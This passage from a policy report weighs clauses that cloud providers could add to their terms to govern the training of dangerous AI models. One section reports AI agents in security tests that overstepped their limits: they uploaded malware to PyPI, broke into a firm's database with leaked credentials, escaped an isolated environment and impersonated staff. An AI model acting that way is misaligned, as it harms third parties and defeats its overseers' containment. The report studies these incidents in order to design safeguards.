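Someone who steals a frontier model's weights hasn't agreed to any terms of use, so the thief can misuse the model even if its developer obeyed every output clause. The developer has to protect the weights while it is training or storing the model, and a training clause could require this. EU and California laws already require it of some large developers, so the clause would matter most for developers those laws don't cover.

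Releasing a model's weights creates a similar problem, even though no crime is involved. A developer that hosts a model can update the filters, close a user's account or switch the model off, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which warns that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

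A cloud customer who publishes a dangerous model with a warning may not break any clause about model outputs, and the person who later misuses the model may never have been the provider's customer. The original training contract is the only one that connects the provider with the developer while precautions are still possible.

Most releases are harmless, though, and open weights let outside researchers study models they could never afford to train. A clause banning publication would sacrifice those benefits to prevent a few dangerous releases. Requiring an assessment before release would sacrifice much less. The assessment would have to include fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did, because testing only whether the model refuses harmful requests would miss most of the danger.

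### Models that acted during testing

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes seven test runs in which four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each run, the model was attempting a security exercise that required it to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

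In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

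Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. However, simulations may not predict behaviour on real systems.

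Other organisations had similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that agents it was testing had acted maliciously on the code-sharing site GitHub. In October, agents in another company's safety evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, but didn't reach any private data.

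None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show that a model can harm strangers before it has any ordinary users. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an internal research model. The providers' existing bans on computer attacks might apply to such break-ins, but only once the attack has begun, and it may go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic did not discover one January 2026 incident until August.

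A clause that only required testing would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during tests. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. A useful clause would therefore have to cover how developers contain a model while they test it. Even then, a more capable model might find its own way out, as OpenAI's did.

### How tenants could avoid a clause

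The largest developers could mostly avoid a clause in a cloud provider's published terms, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train largely on their parent companies' machines, and OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate their contracts. A somewhat smaller developer could rent from a provider that hadn't adopted the clause, perhaps SpaceX.

People with small projects have even more choices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Restoring the virus-related abilities of Maiwald and colleagues' largest model took less than a day on a single H100. No agreement among American hyperscalers could prevent everyone who might misuse one chip from getting access to one.

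Moving a frontier-scale training run is much harder. Few companies have 160,000 accelerators to spare, and foreign alternatives are limited. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in China has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If all the large American clouds adopted the same clause, a careless newcomer would have trouble finding enough machines elsewhere.

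### What verification would add

A clause by itself relies largely on customers' honesty and on tips like the one that led Microsoft to cut off services to the Israeli military unit. But it could get a company's executives to discuss safety before training starts, because a lawyer would ask them to sign a promise.

With verification, the provider would have some way to check that promise. How much this would help depends on the kind of training.

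| Training | Clause alone | Clause with verification |
|---|---|---|
| Careless frontier model | Prompts honest companies to test; large customers may negotiate an exemption | Provider can spot the run and ask for evidence of testing and containment |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Gives the provider clearer grounds to act on a tip | Data checks may catch some attackers on hosted services; little effect on a few rented chips |
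| Specialist biology model | Prompts well-meaning scientists to assess risks | Identity checks may deter some attackers; many can use other machines |

Verification would help most with frontier models, whose training is hard to hide. The provider could require an independent report on the model for continued access. It could also check, without looking at the model, whether a test machine has a route to the internet. In Anthropic's case, such a check might have exposed the configuration mistake before the models started work.

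A cloud provider cannot tell from bills and power readings what data a small fine-tuning run uses or what the run is for. Checking everyone who rents a few chips more closely would burden thousands of ordinary customers, and a determined attacker could buy a workstation instead of renting.

Without verification, a clause could also disadvantage honest developers. A company that tests its model properly pays for specialists and may have to delay a release, while a dishonest competitor can agree to the same clause and skip the testing.

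## What a clause on training dangerous models would need to say

A clause on dangerous training needs four elements: a trigger that determines which training runs it covers, a duty for the tenant, evidence that the provider will accept, and a consequence if the tenant breaks the rule. Existing terms contain examples of each. The mining ban has a simple trigger and needs little evidence. Microsoft's voice-cloning rules set out a duty (getting the speaker's consent) and the evidence for it (a recording).

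Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add rules on AI development to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. Most of the detailed designs for such rules are proposals for laws, but a contract could borrow from them.

### Four earlier designs

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that American cloud companies check any customer whose computing approaches a set threshold. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would take note when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached 100% without completing the checks. Customers would have to name their directors and ultimate owners and explain broadly what the computing was for. A provider can compare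 names with government registers, but Egan and Heim concede that it would struggle to verify a stated purpose.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal included similar checks on foreign customers. Its proposed requirement to report large training runs lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers: securers, who protect customers' models from theft; record keepers, who store information that could help investigators trace a model after an incident; verifiers, who check what customers tell them; and enforcers, who restrict customers who break the rules. One of their suggestions would suit a contract well. Before giving a developer access to the chips for a very large run, the provider could ask for proof that the developer had notified the government. The provider would only need to check a receipt and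 would not have to judge the model itself. The paper's American case study relied on the same executive order, so the notification duty it describes no longer exists.

Microsoft went further in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (May 2023), which proposed government licences for highly capable models and the data centres behind them. Developers would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, have internal and outside experts test the model, and pass several checkpoints. Data centre operators would need strong security, and might have to report computing use that looked like a large training run. Microsoft argued that society shouldn't rely on developers' "good judgment and self-restraint alone". Congress has not created such a system, and Microsoft's published terms impose no similar conditions on tenants.

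The design that came closest to becoming law was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. When a customer used enough computing to train such a model, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
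- repeat these checks each time the customer used that much computing again
- keep records for seven years
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models

The bill defined a cluster as machines with a combined peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or fewer if speed is measured with shorter numbers, which the chips process faster. A data centre with 50,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days at 40% utilisation, yet its operator might have had none of these duties. The fines for operators were also small, at most $50,000 for a first violation, when the customer might be paying more than $100 million.

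Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and might create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The bill's successor, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, kept the plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute but dropped the duties on cluster operators.

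| Design | Trigger | Duty | Evidence | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Compute, with regular reviews of the threshold | Customer identifies its owners and explains its purpose | Company registers, patterns of use | Provider pauses or ends access |
| Heim and colleagues | Mainly compute | Customer follows the law and the provider's terms | Usage records, perhaps cryptographic proofs later | Anything from slower service to a closed account |
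| Microsoft | Compute at first, later tested ability | Developer and data centre obtain licences | Expert tests, reports to a regulator | A regulator enforces the licences |
| SB 1047 | Compute and cost | Operator checks customers; developer writes a safety protocol and tests the model | Operator's records, yearly independent audits of the developer | Fines and court orders |

Newer federal proposals have made little progress. The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 would permit providers to report suspected misuse but not require them to. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By mid-September, Congress expected no vote on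 AI regulation soon (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*).

### Choosing the trigger

All four designs start with compute because a provider can estimate it from the bill during training. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and no practical threshold would cover a small biology model.

A trigger based on purpose can cover a training run of any size, and it comes closest to what most people would want to forbid. But the provider has to find out what the tenant intends, and a tenant who means no harm can still build something dangerous.

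The type of data is a more objective test than purpose. President Biden's executive order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a contract could require a risk assessment before anyone trained a model on viruses that infect humans. This would cover someone who trains a pathogen model out of curiosity, but also nearly everyone developing vaccines against those viruses. A provider renting out accelerators would also have to trust the customer's description of the data.

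Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to measure its danger, but the results arrive late. Microsoft's blueprint called a capability threshold more durable than a compute threshold but "unquestionably more complex", and proposed starting with a compute threshold and replacing it soon afterwards. More than three years later, the thresholds in EU and California law still use compute.

A single score for general ability would be simpler to write into a clause. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Developers can measure it throughout training. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, taken as a geometric average, its perplexity is 8.

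But a low score doesn't show which subjects a model is good at, and the measure would be useless for a protein model, which may not predict English at all. A clause based on ability would therefore need a separate test for each danger, such as hacking or weapons design.

### Two illustrative clauses

No provider uses the following two clauses. They are illustrations, written to show what different triggers would do.

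> **Illustration 1, a purpose clause.** The customer may not use any service, including rented computing power, to train or fine-tune a model for the purpose of making or using a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or of attacking computer systems without their owners' permission. The customer may do research on defending against these harms. If the provider reasonably suspects a breach, it may ask what the model is for and suspend the training until it receives a credible explanation.

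> **Illustration 2, a testing clause.** Before using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, counting computing from all sources, the customer must publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the customer will contain the model and test whether it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through misuse or its own actions. The customer must publish a summary of the results, confirmed by an independent tester, within 30 days of finishing training and before any release. If the customer fails to meet either requirement, the provider may suspend the customer's access to accelerators on five business days' notice.

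The wording about damage simplifies SB 1047's definition of "critical harm", which includes some harms from models acting with little human supervision. The compute threshold comes from the EU. On H100s at 40% of peak speed and $2 an hour, a training run at that threshold costs about $14 million.

| Tenant | Purpose clause | Testing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Untested frontier model, rented accelerators | No breach | Breach if there is no framework at 10²⁵ FLOP |
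| Pathogen model, rented accelerators | Breach when training starts | Run too small |
| Pathogen model, hosted fine-tuning | Breach when training starts | Run too small |
| Malware from a hosted model | Doesn't apply, because the tenant trains nothing | Doesn't apply |
| Pathogen model trained out of curiosity | Probably no breach | Run too small |
| Vaccine laboratory | Allowed, but may face questions and a suspension | Usually too small |
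| Large model that generates cartoons | No breach | Full duties, despite little danger |

The purpose clause improves on existing terms mainly because it covers training on rented accelerators even when that training is legal. The provider would probably still need a tip to learn of a breach.

Drafters could extend the clause to tenants who train a dangerous model out of curiosity by borrowing the knowledge standard from export controls. The clause would then forbid training a model while aware of "a high probability" that somebody would use it to make a weapon. That might cover a person who planned to put the weights online, but it could also worry virologists whose published models could conceivably be misused. A narrower clause could require a risk assessment for certain kinds of data.

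An attacker can also claim the exception for defensive research, so the provider would need evidence from somebody other than the tenant. For a university laboratory, this could be a letter from the committee that already reviews its work with dangerous organisms. A new company without such a committee would have more trouble proving its good intentions, and might lose days of work while it tried.

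The testing clause would apply to the careless frontier developer while its model was still in training. The 90-day run described earlier, which uses 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would pass the threshold after about 29 days. If the developer had no framework, it would risk losing access to its chips with two months of training left. The clause would also cover a model that the developer kept for internal research, which the EU's law might not.

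The deadline for test results is weaker because by then the developer can copy the weights elsewhere and no longer needs the chips for training. A better version would use checkpoints, as Microsoft suggests, and require some tests before the run could continue past certain amounts of compute.

The eight-chip fine-tuning run uses about one eighteen-thousandth of the clause's threshold. Counting the original model's training compute as well wouldn't be sensible, because Llama 3 405B took well over 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a shop that fine-tuned it on a few hundred customer emails would then need a published safety framework.

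Counting compute from every source should stop a developer from avoiding the duty by splitting a run between clouds, at least if the developer is honest. Banks have faced a similar problem, called structuring. After American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers divided their money into smaller amounts, and Congress eventually made that a crime. Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers share information to detect split runs, but warn that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

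Adopting both clauses would cover careless companies and deliberate attackers, but not curious tenants. The provider could also set the testing threshold fairly high, because the testing clause would no longer be its only protection against dangerous models.

### Objections to cloud companies as gatekeepers

#### Privacy

The testing clause requires little private information, because the framework is public and an independent tester examines the model. The purpose clause is more intrusive, because a suspected tenant has to explain confidential research. Anything the provider learns may also reach a government. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. A foreign developer could reasonably worry about sending an American company a detailed account of its model's abilities. The provider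 can reduce this risk by asking for the tester's signed confirmation instead of the full results. SB 1047 dealt with a related concern by letting developers redact their published safety protocols to protect trade secrets and public safety.

#### Cost to small developers

Customer checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with rules against financial crime in 2022. A cloud scheme with a high threshold would involve far fewer customers. If independent testing cost $500,000, it would add about 4% to the cost of a $14 million training run, which a company that could fund the run could probably afford. A university laboratory would never reach the threshold. The purpose clause would cost most tenants nothing, but a week's suspension would hurt a small company under suspicion more than a large one.

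#### Private companies acting as regulators

A cloud company has no democratic mandate to decide which models people may build, and it may compete with the customer it is judging. A tenant cut off by mistake could go to court, but might lose the training run before a judge ruled. This objection is strongest against a vague clause that lets the provider decide what counts as dangerous. The testing clause gives the provider less discretion, since the provider mainly has to check that two documents exist and that an independent tester has confirmed the results. Heim and colleagues also want any legal scheme to include an appeals process. A contract could do the same by letting an outside arbitrator review a suspension within days.

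A provider might also be too lenient. Heim and colleagues warn that when a cloud company and an AI developer have close financial ties, both gain from rapid progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommend outside scrutiny of such partnerships and a scheme to protect whistleblowers. The history of banking supports their concern. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators failed to enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty. Nobody can fine a provider such as AWS for failing to enforce a clause it adopted voluntarily, so it could easily overlook violations by an important customer.

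#### Customers moving to other clouds

A provider could adopt the purpose clause alone and should lose very little business, because honest customers don't need the right to train models for making weapons. The testing clause is harder to adopt alone, since a developer in a hurry might prefer a competitor that doesn't require testing. Providers that agreed on a common clause might be accused of acting as a cartel, though a shared standard from an independent body would carry less risk than a private agreement.

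Egan and Heim accept that American rules could push some customers towards countries with weaker oversight. Heim and colleagues discuss a possible solution in which the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries with adequate oversight of computing. They acknowledge that this could seriously harm the American chip industry, and it would work only while the United States and the allies kept their lead in hardware.

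### Thresholds that age

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary companies pass it. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If improved methods halved the compute needed each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years, barely above the threshold in the testing clause.

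In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that the problem is now more fundamental, because models gain more of their ability after training. Developers can let a model reason for longer, let it try a problem many times, or connect it to tools and a lasting memory. They can also compress capable models to run on consumer hardware. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10²⁴ FLOP in one that does more computation when it runs. The second model would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

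Regular updates would help a threshold keep up with cheaper computing and better training methods. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise its compute thresholds every year from 2027, but it fixed the minimum cost at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. If computing prices keep falling at the current rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $140 million today would cost about $48 million in three years. The bill would then have exempted it, however low the agency set the compute threshold. Egan and Heim propose a more flexible threshold, which the government could lower as methods improve or raise if society became better at managing the risks. AWS could update a contractual threshold faster than any legislature could change a legal one, by posting new terms.

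Updates can't address abilities that a model gains when it runs. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve closer attention, but wants separate rules for how developers run them. The paper examines 20 methods for monitoring or controlling running models, and some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the weights.

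Cloud providers could help here too, since they run many models as well as hosting their training. But a few large training runs are much easier to supervise than millions of short requests, and monitoring individual requests intrudes more on users' privacy. More modestly, the testing clause could require new tests whenever a developer gave a model powerful new tools or much more time to reason. On rented accelerators, the provider would usually have to rely on the developer to report the change.
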